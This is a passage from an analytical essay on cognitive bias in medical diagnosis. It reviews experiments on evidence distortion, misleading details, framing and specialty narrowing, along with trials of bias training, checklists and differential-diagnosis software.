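These ratings could not show whether doctors were overrating the evidence for their favourite or underrating the evidence for its rival. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, reused the scenarios with 139 British family doctors and separated the two. One scenario concerned Patricia, whose tiredness could come from depression or diabetes. A neutral cue was her remark that she didn't feel like doing much in the evenings except watching television. Doctors rated from 0 to 10 how strongly this supported depression, and separately how strongly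 it supported diabetes. For each cue, Nurek and colleagues then calculated:

Distortion towards the leading diagnosis = doctor's rating for it − average control rating for it

Distortion against the trailing diagnosis = average control rating for it − doctor's rating for it

The average was 0.20 for the leading diagnosis, not reliably different from zero, and 0.89 for the trailing one. A second experiment, which compared doctors' ratings with their own baseline ratings a month apart, gave consistent results. Doctors mostly discounted evidence for the trailing diagnosis rather than inflating evidence for the leading one.

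Small distortions can add up. In a hypothetical example, a doctor puts heart failure at 60% and lung disease at 40%, then hears four neutral findings and misreads each as favouring heart failure by 1.3 to 1. The odds of heart failure rise from 1.5 to about 4.3, so its probability reaches 81% instead of staying at 60%. If a later finding favours lung disease by 3 to 1, the probability of heart failure falls only to 59%, and it remains the leading diagnosis. Without the distortion, it would have fallen to 33%.

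Something like this may happen in practice, but the evidence that doctors commit to the steer is less striking than it looks. At the end of one scenario in the 2012 experiment, the physicians read cues that contradicted the steer. Kostopoulou and colleagues found that 56% of those who had followed the steer stayed with it. In Nurek and colleagues' version, the contradicting cues were the ones that had steered other doctors the opposite way, so by the end all the doctors had read the same evidence, only in different orders. If the earlier experiment was balanced in the same way, about half of the doctors might have stayed with the steer even if they weren't committed to it. The better evidence is that doctors who distorted more were more likely to stay, with an odds ratio of 1.4 (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

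Some of the distortion might be reasonable. The control doctors rated each cue as if it came from a new patient, while the others already knew several things about Patricia. A remark can mean something different in a patient with other symptoms of diabetes. This seems unlikely to explain all of the distortion, since the researchers chose the cues to be neutral. The doctors also couldn't choose which questions to ask. In a real consultation, a doctor who discounts a disease will probably also ask fewer questions about it.

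### Recent cases and striking details

In *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy among internal medicine residents* (2010), Silvia Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam tested availability bias, the tendency to think a disease more likely because an example comes easily to mind. Residents worked on one set of cases and then diagnosed new ones, some of which looked like the earlier cases but had different causes. Second-year residents made errors consistent with the bias. A doctor who has just seen several cases of flu has some reason to expect another, because infections spread, but the written cases in the experiment were unrelated, so the earlier ones gave residents no such reason.

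In *Why do doctors make mistakes?* (2014), Mamede and colleagues put the misleading material in the case itself. They gave 72 internal medicine residents 12 vignettes, half simple and half complex, with a salient distracting feature at the beginning, at the end or not at all. The distracting feature lowered the residents' accuracy.

Senior doctors are vulnerable to this as well. *Misleading one detail* surveyed 51 attending doctors (fully trained hospital physicians) in internal medicine, who each diagnosed ten vignettes that contained a single misleading detail. They were wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 30% without the detail. Warning them that some information might be misleading did not improve their accuracy. People who write such cases choose details that are likely to mislead, so the 90% doesn't estimate how often details mislead doctors in practice, but the difference between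 90% and 30% is very large for one detail.

### Measuring premature closure by reading time

None of these experiments measures premature closure directly. Al Essa, Mamede and colleagues tried to do so with the distracting-feature method. They reasoned that people would read the rest of a case faster if a misleading detail made them settle on the wrong disease, and more slowly if it made them weigh two diseases against each other.

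The participants were 58 fourth-year medical students in the United Arab Emirates who had not yet begun clinical training. Each diagnosed 12 vignettes, of which four had no distracting feature, four had one at the beginning and four had one at the end. The history, physical examination and laboratory tests appeared on separate screens, and the software recorded how long students spent on each screen.

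One vignette describes a 45-year-old lawyer who drinks heavily and has pain in the upper abdomen. He also has spider naevi (small clusters of dilated blood vessels) on his chest, swollen ankles, shrunken testicles and a liver with an irregular surface. The correct diagnosis is cirrhosis, or scarring of the liver. The distractor is an operation for prostate cancer five years earlier, and the researchers counted a student's answer of "recurrent prostate cancer" as a distractor-related error. Two experts scored each diagnosis as correct (1), partly correct (0.5) or wrong (0).

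| Average result | No distracting feature | Feature early | Feature late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Errors matching the feature | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Reading time per word, in seconds | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.46 |

The feature significantly lowered accuracy whether it appeared early or late, and the difference between the two positions could be due to chance. Errors that matched the feature rose to between two and three times their original rate. Al Essa and colleagues describe this as an increase of around 60%, which doesn't fit their averages. They may have divided the increase by the higher rate instead of the lower one.

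Students' reading time fell significantly, by about 11%, only when the distracting feature came early. Al Essa and colleagues conclude that they have measured premature closure directly, probably for the first time. The result counts against the idea that an early distractor makes students spend longer weighing competing diagnoses, because they would then have read more slowly.

The experiment is weaker evidence that closing early caused the errors. The late feature produced nearly as many matching errors as the early one without a significant fall in reading time, so faster reading cannot be necessary for the feature to mislead. The reported times are also averages for each condition, so they don't show whether the students who sped up gave the wrong diagnosis. With the early feature, reading time fell by about 11 seconds over a 200-word case, and part of that fall came from the history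 screen, where the feature itself appeared.

Faster reading can also have other causes. Al Essa and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have shown confirmation bias, reading the later findings mainly to check their first idea rather than to compare diseases. Students may also read faster whenever the answer seems clear, even when they have correctly recognized cirrhosis.

The instructions probably made premature closure more likely. They told students to imagine a busy emergency room and to work as fast as they could without sacrificing accuracy, and added that "the first impression is often correct". Students in every condition read these instructions, so they can't explain the difference between conditions, but they may have enlarged it.

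A bigger problem is how little the students knew. Even without a distracting feature they scored only 0.27, so most of their diagnoses were wrong. If a student misses cirrhosis because they can't recognize it, the error isn't premature closure. Al Essa and colleagues reply that residents showed similar patterns of accuracy and error in earlier experiments. Those results support the finding that distracting features mislead people, but the evidence on reading time still comes from these students.

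### Rewording a case without adding to it

A strict test of diagnostic framing presents the same facts in different words, whereas a distracting feature adds information. Monick and Zhang (2025) came closer to a strict test in *Cognitive Frame and Time Pressure as Moderators Of Clinical Reasoning*. They gave 39 emergency physicians in the Philadelphia area one of two versions of a pulmonary embolism case. The specific version opened with familiar clues to embolism, such as recent surgery, "hemoptysis" and "tachycardia". The other scattered the same findings through the text in plainer terms, such as "blood-tinged sputum" and a heart rate of 110. About half the physicians had at most 62 seconds to read the case, and all then listed their three most likely diagnoses.

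The version physicians read affected whether they listed embolism at all (p = 0.01). The evidence for an effect of the time limit was weaker (p = 0.09), and the sample was too small to test whether a time limit strengthens the framing effect. Among the 32 physicians who listed embolism, those who had read the specific version were much more likely to put it first (odds ratio 13.6, confidence interval 2.2 to 85.9), as were those with a time limit (odds ratio 13.0, confidence interval 1.4 to 121.4). The intervals are so wide that the true effects could be modest or very large. This comparison also excludes physicians who did not list embolism, and because the version influenced who listed it, the remaining groups are no longer fully random.

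The framing in this experiment pointed towards the intended diagnosis, so it helped the doctors who received it. The result is still evidence of inconsistency, because blood-tinged sputum is hemoptysis, and a doctor's list of possible diagnoses should not depend on which term the writer used or where in the case it appeared. Monick and Zhang varied both the terms and the order, so their result can't show which mattered.

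### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge

Researchers mostly agree that misleading cues cause errors but disagree about why. One view, from Kahneman's work, is that people take mental shortcuts that lead to predictable mistakes. Norman summarizes Kahneman as holding that education and experience do little to remove these biases. Croskerry and many other medical writers think instead that doctors who learn to recognize biases can catch their mistakes in time. Norman, Henk Schmidt and Mamede think doctors are misled mainly when they lack knowledge of the diseases involved. According to Al Essa and colleagues, the most important knowledge is of the findings that distinguish one disease from another that looks like it.

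If faulty reasoning causes diagnostic errors, a misleading cue should affect knowledgeable doctors as much as less knowledgeable ones, time pressure should strengthen its effect, and training in biases should help. If missing knowledge causes them, doctors who know the distinguishing findings should resist the cue, and teaching those findings should work better than teaching a list of biases. The experiments on misleading cues mostly test the predictions about knowledge and time pressure, while trials of training test those about teaching.

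The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Monick and Zhang cite two experiments in which doctors asked to work fast were as accurate as doctors asked to be thorough, and another in which time pressure did harm. The evidence on knowledge favors Norman's side somewhat more. Al Essa and colleagues cite several experiments by Mamede's group as showing that bias has no effect on physicians who know enough about the relevant diseases. Kostopoulou's more experienced doctors also showed less distortion, although they may differ from younger doctors in ways other than knowledge.

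Norman's stronger objection is that a purely Bayesian system would also shift towards the wrong disease, which implies that the students in Al Essa and colleagues' experiment may not have been biased at all. Such a system would shift by the same amount whether the distracting feature came early or late. Norman reports confirming this by using AI to model a Bayesian diagnosis of the cirrhosis case. The students' results are roughly compatible with it, because early and late features did not differ significantly in their effect on accuracy.

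This argument fits well with the emphasis on knowledge, because a doctor has to know the likelihoods in Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cirrhosis and recurrent cancer start out equally probable in the lawyer's case. His physical signs favour cirrhosis by 10 to 1, and his history of cancer favours recurrence by 4 to 1. A doctor who knows what the signs mean puts cirrhosis at 71%. A student who doesn't recognize them can reason just as correctly from the history alone and be misled into putting cirrhosis at 20%.

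Norman's argument would be stronger with an estimate of how much the distracting features should have changed the students' diagnoses. Without one, the experiment can't show whether they overreacted. The Bayesian account also does not explain why a neutral cue counts for less when it supports the less favored diagnosis, or why the same findings lead to a different list of diagnoses when the writer describes them in plainer words.

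A simple lack of knowledge doesn't explain everything either. The attending doctors in *Misleading one detail* diagnosed 70% of cases correctly without the detail and 10% with it, so they clearly knew most of the diseases. They may have been able to recognize these diseases but not to tell them apart from competing diagnoses. That explanation doesn't fit Monick and Zhang's physicians, who presumably all knew that blood-tinged sputum can be a sign of embolism. They were randomly assigned to the versions they read, so a difference in knowledge is unlikely to explain the result.

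Norman's broader claim, that errors come from failing to access the right knowledge, is consistent with such cases. But if the way a case is presented determines which knowledge comes to mind, this is close to what the other side means by a framing effect. Much of the remaining disagreement is about remedies. The knowledge account is the better supported of the two for students and unfamiliar diseases, but the experiments on suggestion and rewording are hard to explain without some flaw in how people use what they know.

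The diagnoses that come to mind probably also depend on a doctor's daily work. Monick and Zhang's second case was interstitial lung disease, a scarring or inflammation of the lung tissue that doctors usually diagnose in outpatient lung clinics. Only 9% of their emergency physicians listed it, too few to analyse. In the New Zealand experiment that the case came from, 52% of a mixed group of emergency and internal medicine physicians listed it. The rates for embolism, which emergency doctors have to consider all the time, were similar in the two experiments, at 82% and 78%.

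## How a doctor's specialty narrows the diagnosis

Specialists see the diseases of their own field every day and may come to suspect them too readily. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, tested whether specialists tend to diagnose cases from other fields as belonging to their own. They gave four patient cases to each of 32 board-certified specialists from four subspecialties of internal medicine.

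The researchers used verbal protocol analysis, in which participants think aloud as they work and researchers classify what they say. This captures diagnoses that a doctor considers and drops, which would not appear in a final written answer, though thinking aloud may make people more careful than usual. The specialists generated more hypotheses within their own field than outside it, and gave those in-field hypotheses higher probabilities. Hashem and colleagues describe this as trying to "pull" cases toward the specialty.

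The experiment produced 128 case workups, but each doctor's four are not independent, so it is evidence about 32 people. With only four cases per doctor, one unusual case could also have affected the result considerably. Neither finding shows that the specialists reached the wrong diagnosis. A kidney specialist knows more kidney diseases than other doctors and may list several before correctly diagnosing something else. The higher probabilities are harder to explain by knowledge, since someone who knows a disease well should also be better at recognizing that a patient doesn't have it.

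*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports that practitioners given common primary care scenarios overestimated the probability of disease by 2 to 10 times, mostly because their estimates before testing were too high. High estimates are therefore not unique to specialists, so the important part of Hashem and colleagues' result is the gap between the probabilities doctors gave to diseases inside and outside their field.

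A much larger survey supports the idea indirectly. In *Physician Variation in Diagnostic Testing for Low Back Pain* (1994), Cherkin, Deyo and colleagues asked American physicians in eight specialties which tests they would order for the same hypothetical patients. For some types of back pain, neurologists and neurosurgeons were twice as likely as other specialists to order a scan. Neurologists and rehabilitation physicians were more than three times as likely to order electromyograms, which record electrical activity in muscles, and rheumatologists were almost twice as likely to order laboratory tests. Because the patients were the same, the differences came from the doctors. But the survey asked about tests rather than diagnoses, and only 43% of the physicians, about 1,100, replied.

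### How the search becomes confined

Training is part of the explanation. In *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, a commentary, the Australian physicians Scott and Campbell (2018) write that specialists handling routine cases in their field go straight from the findings to a diagnosis using a small set of learned if-then rules, and rarely form and test hypotheses. This is efficient for the diseases the rules cover, but when the patient is more complicated, the same knowledge still comes to mind automatically and influences what the specialist notices.

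Some diagnoses are also defined by symptoms that fall within one specialty. Gastroenterologists diagnose irritable bowel syndrome and rheumatologists diagnose fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread pain, usually without a test that confirms either. *“Medically unexplained” symptoms and symptom disorders in primary care* points out that the criteria for irritable bowel syndrome cover only the gut, although a patient with abdominal pain and bloating may also be tired and unable to concentrate. *Functional somatic disorders* calls the boundaries between such syndromes rather arbitrary, because many patients meet the criteria for more than one, but recommends keeping them because doctors and many patients find them useful. The diagnosis these patients receive may therefore depend on which clinic they attend, even if no one has made a mistake.

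Every clinic has its own diagnostic scope, the range of diagnoses found among its patients. Its doctors know this largely from the diagnoses they and their colleagues have recorded. If they never consider a disease, they never record it, and it appears not to occur there. Colleagues who later discover a missed diagnosis could correct this impression, but Scott and Campbell say they rarely tell the doctor who missed it, for fear of damaging the relationship. A heart clinic could therefore miss the same lung disease for years without finding out, and a language model trained on its records or told to answer as a cardiologist might miss it too.

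A referral letter can narrow the search before the specialist meets the patient. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, tested this on Dutch medical interns still in clinical training. Each diagnosed six fictional patients from letters sent to an emergency department. Two letters gave only the main complaint, two suggested the correct diagnosis and two suggested a plausible wrong one. Several wrong suggestions pointed to a different organ, such as appendicitis when the patient had a twisted ovary, or a heart attack when the patient had a stomach ulcer.

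| Average result | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Alternative diagnoses listed | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

Interns listed fewer alternatives when the letter included a suggested diagnosis, whether or not it was right, but the suggestion had no significant effect on accuracy. This counts somewhat against the idea that a misleading letter usually produces a wrong diagnosis. But the main analysis included only 39 interns, each of whom saw two cases per condition, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The interns also had no specialty to reinforce the suggestion. Staal and colleagues think inexperience may have protected the interns, because they had to reason through each case instead of recognizing a pattern. In the twisted ovary case, a correct suggestion seemed to help, as 6 of the 12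 interns who received it made the right diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 12 who received no suggestion.

After several referrals, a specialist may also assume that someone else has already ruled out everything outside the specialty. LSU Law's *Specialty Blinders*, a short legal text, illustrates this with a woman in her mid-50s who went to an emergency room after her own doctor couldn't explain her abdominal pain. The emergency doctor's list of possible diagnoses included an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the body's main artery. The hospital admitted her under a gynaecologist, who found cervical cancer, and she then moved to the gynaecology service of a regional cancer centre.

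Over the next couple of weeks she complained of more pain than the cancer should have caused. Her doctors assumed it was partly psychological and asked a psychiatrist to see her. When the pain suddenly became much worse, staff gave her a tranquillizer. Three hours later someone examined her and found that no blood was reaching her legs, because the aneurysm had clotted.

Unlike the woman whose tuberculosis doctors treated as heart failure, this patient had been correctly diagnosed. She did have cancer, and it explained part of her pain, which probably made the second disease, an aneurysm, harder to see. The first hospital had included an aneurysm among the possible diagnoses, but her doctors at the cancer centre considered only gynaecological cancer and its complications. The case settled before trial, so no court tested this account, and patients whom a narrow search doesn't harm seldom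 sue. The case shows how a diagnosis can be lost in a chain of referrals, but not how often this happens.

### The argument for generalists

About 10% of primary care visits lead to a referral, and up to half of those referrals involve uncertainty about the diagnosis. Specialists therefore see many patients whose illness nobody has yet traced to an organ. Scott and Campbell argue that doctors who know only one organ system are poorly equipped to help these patients, especially those who are old or frail, or who have several diseases and take drugs that interact.

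They describe what can follow as a game of "pass the parcel". A joint specialist who finds nothing wrong with the joints guesses that the problem is in the nerves and sends the patient to a neurologist. Each new specialist may overestimate how strongly the symptoms point to a serious disease in their own field, partly because they fear missing the one case in a thousand. They order more tests, and sensitive tests produce false alarms and reveal harmless abnormalities. The patient can end up with several organs declared normal and no diagnosis. In an audit of 120 specialists' replies to family doctors' diagnostic questions, only 57.5% stated a specific diagnosis.

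The direct evidence for this argument is thin. To support the claim that specialists favour their own diseases, Scott and Campbell cite Hashem and colleagues' experiment, a study of whether a university hospital needed a family doctor as a consultant, and research by Weingarten and colleagues (2002). In the last of these, specialists working outside their field gave hospital patients less efficient and lower-quality care than generalists did, even after adjustment for how ill the patients were. But efficiency and quality of care are broader outcomes than diagnosis. The audit is also hard to interpret, because "this is not her heart" can be an honest and useful reply.

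Summaries can overstate the argument that specialty narrows diagnosis. According to AHRQ PSNet's *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses* (2018), a US government digest of Scott and Campbell's commentary, specialists are more vulnerable to anchoring than generalists in complex cases, but Scott and Campbell wrote that clinicians of all kinds hold on to their first diagnosis more than they should.

Scott and Campbell's first remedy is broader training. In 2017, 15% of Australia's advanced trainees in adult medicine were already training in a second specialty, and two-thirds of those had chosen general medicine. Scott and Campbell also want specialists to consult a generalist early in puzzling cases, and to check whether a new problem could be an unusual sign of disease in another organ. They recommend that specialists justify their diagnoses against contrary evidence, ask patients which diagnosis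 they think is most likely, and invite family doctors to report mistakes.

Feedback seems the most promising of these, because it could correct a clinic's mistaken idea of its own scope. Second opinions suggest that there are diagnostic errors to report. In one programme that Scott and Campbell cite, the second specialist changed the diagnosis in 15% of cases, and in 22% to 26% in fields such as neurology and rheumatology. But patients who ask for a second opinion probably have more doubtful diagnoses than most, and the second doctor isn't always right. Checking a new symptom against the patient's existing diseases could backfire, because doctors often wrongly blame a chronic disease for a new complaint.

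### When specialists are right to suspect their own diseases

Specialists diagnose more accurately than other doctors within their own field. *The Diagnostic Yield of the Multidisciplinary Discussion in Patients With COVID-19 Pneumonia* compared individual doctors' diagnoses in 27 cases with the diagnosis a team reached after discussion, with autopsy results available. A doctor from outside lung medicine was right in 41% of cases, a lung specialist in 74% and a pathologist in 93%. The specialists may have helped set the standard they were judged against, which would inflate their scores.

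They also see a selected group of patients. Sox (1996), in *Characteristics of Primary Care Decision-making*, reanalysed data on 1,074 American patients with chest pain. Two groups had come to hospital for coronary arteriography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, and the other two had sought care themselves. Each patient had a score based on seven items, such as age, smoking and whether exertion brought on the pain. Sox's counts give these rates of coronary artery disease:

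| Patients | All scores | Score 10–14 | Score 15–19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred, first group | 75% | 67% | 91% |
| Referred, second group | 72% | 70% | 83% |
| Self-referred, veterans' hospital | 33% | 21% | 71% |
| Self-referred, health plan | 8% | 10% | 30% |

Two patients with equally suggestive histories can therefore have very different chances of disease. At a score of 10 to 14, about two-thirds of the referred patients had coronary disease, compared with a tenth to a fifth of the others. A cardiologist may therefore be right to suspect heart disease more readily than a family doctor would from the same history.

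Bayes' rule shows where this stops being true. It is easier to use here in its odds form:

Odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common a finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. Sox uses a hypothetical test with a ratio of 10 for a positive result. For a patient from the first referred group, the odds of coronary disease start at about 3 to 1, and a positive test raises them to 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. For a patient from the health plan, the odds start at about 0.087 to 1, and the same result raises them to 0.87 to 1, a probability of 46%.

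Suppose a patient like those in the health plan is sent to the heart clinic through a booking error or on another specialist's guess. A cardiologist who assumes the clinic's usual 75% chance of disease will be almost certain of the diagnosis after a positive test, even though the patient's actual chance is slightly below 50%. The 75% is sound only if the patient arrived by the usual route, or if the cardiologist can't tell which patients didn't. Even a proper referral can be weaker evidence of disease than it seems. Sox notes that family doctors also refer patients after treating them unsuccessfully for a probable disease, and the failed treatment makes that disease less likely.

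The specialists in Hashem and colleagues' experiment were more like the cardiologist with the misdirected patient, because researchers had chosen their cases and no family doctor had referred the patients to a particular clinic. They may have applied probabilities that were roughly correct for their usual patients to cases where those probabilities were wrong. If so, the experiment is evidence that specialists don't adjust enough when a patient arrives by an unusual route, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge their ordinary patients.

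Even with a correct prior, a specialist still has to consider other diseases, since a quarter of the first referred group did not have coronary disease. One negative test doesn't rule out coronary disease either. A patient who started with a 75% chance of having it still has a 37% chance after a negative result on Sox's hypothetical test. A lung specialist who reads "cardiology found nothing" and stops considering the heart would miss coronary disease in more than a third of such patients.

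## Trials of training, checklists and earlier diagnostic software

Researchers have tried to prevent these errors in two ways. Some train doctors and hope the training carries over to later patients. Others intervene during the diagnosis, with a checklist, an instruction to think again or a list of possible diseases. The results of these trials are a reasonable standard for language models, which ought to help doctors at least as much as a two-hour class or a simple list.

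### Teaching doctors about biases

Cognitive forcing strategies are routines in which a doctor stops, asks which bias might be at work and deliberately counters it. For *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (2014), Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues taught these strategies to final-year medical students at McMaster during a four-week placement in emergency medicine. The 90-minute seminar followed Croskerry's approach and covered two biases, availability bias and the tendency to stop searching after finding one abnormality. Eight groups of students (145 people) attended the seminar, and the next three groups (46 people) used that time for private study. More than three weeks later, all the students tried to diagnose six relevant cases in their end-of-placement exam.

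| Result | Seminar | No seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Searched for a second diagnosis when there was one | 52% | 48% |
| Named a second diagnosis when there was none | 64% | 77% |
| Recognized an uncommon disease that resembled a common one | 45% | 45% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Students in both groups were at least as likely to name a second diagnosis when none existed as when one did. They hardly needed encouragement to keep searching, but they couldn't tell which cases had a second diagnosis.

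The trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also allocated students by date rather than at random. Forgetting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because an earlier pilot study found no effect even immediately after the teaching, though it lacked an adequate control group. Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors, who rely more on quick recognition, might benefit more than students.

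At least one trial had a better result. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomized trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who learned about biases made fewer errors on vignettes about bipolar disorder in children. Training on a single condition may also have taught them about the condition itself.

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman (2016) says that teaching people to recognize biases is ineffective. In the 2026 reply to Al Essa and colleagues, Norman still sees little evidence that it works. This later statement adds little independent support, because it cites a review from 2012 and Norman was one of the researchers on the McMaster trial.

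A December 2025 review, *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, gives more encouraging results. Of the studies it covers, 92% reported some improvement, and six randomized trials together showed a significant benefit. But it covers clinical reasoning teaching in general, with plenty of practice and feedback, and it measures students' performance rather than misdiagnoses. The 92% figure may also be too high if unsuccessful courses went unpublished.

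Statistics teaching may reduce the effects of gain-or-loss wording, which is a different problem from diagnostic framing. Borracci and colleagues repeated their questionnaire after biostatistics courses and found that several framing effects had shrunk, more consistently in students than in residents. The study had no control group, and the students' course was longer than the residents'.

### Teaching the differences between look-alike diseases

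Researchers who blame missing knowledge for diagnostic errors would instead teach doctors which findings separate similar diseases. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) tested this in *‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* with 91 second-year internal medicine residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. They randomly assigned each resident to a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice.

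For each vignette, residents wrote down a diagnosis, then listed the findings that supported it, those that contradicted it and any expected findings that were missing. They did the same for alternative diagnoses and picked out the findings that pointed to only one disease. Finally, they compared their work with tables that four experts had filled in.

A week later, in what seemed to be a separate study, the residents read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis among some unrelated ones. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all had other causes. Each resident had therefore just read a misleadingly similar case for only three of the six.

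Mamede and colleagues divide the residents by whether they had studied the diseases that the look-alike could be confused with. Those who had not had instead studied the diseases in the other three cases, which makes the published comparison hard to follow. The same averages are clearer when arranged by what residents had studied:

| Average accuracy (0 to 1) | Had studied these diseases | Had not |
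|---|---|---|
| After a misleading look-alike | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without one | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Seeing a look-alike made residents about a third less accurate on diseases they had not studied, but made almost no difference on those they had. The gap of 0.16 in the top row has a confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.27, while the gap in the bottom row could be due to chance. If the exercise worked by adding knowledge, it should have raised accuracy in both rows, but a trial of this size could have missed a small rise.

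Residents got most cases wrong, even on diseases they had studied. Nobody tested them again after that week, and Mamede and colleagues doubt that one session's effect would last. The protection also covers only the diseases in the exercise, so a teaching hospital would need a separate exercise for each common complaint, probably repeated several times.

*Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* supports the idea with a similar experiment on 62 residents in the Netherlands. Those who knew more of the distinguishing findings averaged 0.35 biased diagnoses across four cases, while those who knew fewer averaged 0.97. The researchers measured this knowledge rather than assigning it at random, so the better-informed residents may have differed in other ways.

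### Reflection and checklists

The lists of findings for and against each disease come from a method called deliberate reflection, which doctors can also use while diagnosing a patient. Mamede and colleagues report that it counteracted availability bias in their 2010 experiment. They add that every earlier method that worked instructed doctors during a case, whereas training beforehand had not lowered error rates.

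Some checklists prompt a similar review. *Toward Safer Diagnoses*, a review article from January 2026, gives the example of TWED, which stands for threat, what else, evidence and dispositional factors. TWED reminds doctors to question their first diagnosis, check that they have enough evidence and consider what might be influencing them. Other checklists name the diseases that can cause a given complaint.

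Trial results are mixed. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) reports a randomized online trial in which medical professionals solved vignettes that tend to induce bias. According to *Diagnostic Reboot*, a study of another reasoning aid, the trial's "SLOW" tool made no difference to diagnostic accuracy. *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (Staal, Hooftman and Gunput, 2022) combined 26 studies of tools for use during diagnosis and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

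According to a US government summary, the review *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016) found that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently helped. Mamede and colleagues cite the same review as evidence that advance training does not reduce errors. Both readings can be right if a prompt to stop and think helps during a case but earlier training does not.

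Unlike reflection, a list of diseases can supply one that the doctor never thought of.

### Software that lists possible diagnoses

In *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999) tested two programs, ILIAD and Quick Medical Reference, at three American medical centres. The 216 participants were senior doctors, residents and fourth-year students in equal numbers. Each listed possible diagnoses for nine difficult cases, first alone and then with one of the programs. The cases came from a set of 36 based on real patients.

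Participants listed the correct diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before they used the software and 45.4% afterwards. They added the correct diagnosis in 12.0% of cases and dropped it in 6.0%, a net gain of about 6 percentage points. Students benefited most. No comparison group reviewed the cases a second time without software, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the case again.

Later programs retrieve the correct diagnosis more often. In *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, the newer program Isabel did so 89% of the time, compared with 62% for ILIAD and 64% for Quick Medical Reference, though results varied widely between studies. These figures are for the software alone. When clinicians and students used Isabel in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, they added an important diagnosis in 94 of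 751 case episodes (12.5%). They dropped no important diagnoses, but they removed an important test from their plans in 44 episodes.

Diagnostic software also depends on doctors choosing to use it. Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues (2014), in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, cite a trial in children's clinics in which junior doctors sought and read advice from the diagnostic program Isabel only about 2% of the time. A doctor who has settled on a diagnosis too early usually feels no need for advice, so software that gives advice only on request will tend to go unused in the cases where it could help most.

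### Early and late suggestions

Kostopoulou and colleagues argue that such software also gives its advice too late. A list of possible diagnoses that arrives before the doctor has formed a hypothesis can prompt them to ask about a disease they might have missed. If it arrives afterwards, the doctor may already have skipped the relevant questions or explained away a finding that didn't fit, and what they type into the program will reflect that. To accept a new suggestion, they would also have to abandon a diagnosis, which is harder than considering one more possibility.

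To test this, Kostopoulou and colleagues randomly assigned 297 British family doctors to early suggestions, late suggestions or none. Each doctor diagnosed nine simulated patients with chest pain, abdominal pain or breathlessness, requesting information from a researcher by phone. In every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. For example, one patient had ovarian cancer that resembled irritable bowel syndrome.

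Doctors in the early group saw a list averaging 17 diseases for at least 20 seconds before they could ask anything. Those in the late group first gave a diagnosis, then saw the diseases that their questions had not ruled out. They could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

The early group diagnosed 69% of cases correctly, the late group 65% and the unaided group 63%. The early group's advantage over unaided doctors was statistically significant (odds ratio 1.31, confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), but the late group's was not. The early group's advantage amounts to about one extra correct diagnosis for every 17 patients. Kostopoulou and colleagues did not report a direct test of early against late suggestions, and the four-point gap between them could be due to chance. The early list always included the correct diagnosis, which no real program can guarantee.

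It isn't clear that the list worked by making doctors search more widely. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* cites research in which family doctors who formed several hypotheses early asked more questions. But Kostopoulou and colleagues detected no difference between the groups in how many questions doctors asked or how long they took. The early group may have asked better questions or interpreted the answers more fairly.

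Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) got a rather different result with Isabel in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian students, residents and practising doctors. Half used the software when they knew only the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and the others used it after reading the whole case.

| Correct diagnosis on the list | Early software | Late software |
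|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only, before software | 12% | 11% |
| Main complaint only, after software | 19% | – |
| Full case, before software | – | 21% |
| Full case, after software | 25% | 30% |

Early use added more hypotheses than late use (2.3 per case against 0.9), but the late group's final accuracy was 5 points higher (confidence interval 1 to 8). The hypothesis in the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, was that early use would help most, but the hypothesis in the published paper is that late use would improve accuracy more.

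The late group's rise from 21% to 30% includes any benefit of a second look, because nobody revised a list without software. A fairer estimate for early use compares the early group's 25% with the 21% that the late group scored on the full case before using the software. This suggests a gain of about 4 points. Nearly all of it came from students, who scored 24% with early use and 13% without software, while practising doctors scored 25% either way. Sibbald and colleagues did not test this comparison, and each subgroup had only 30 to 37 people.

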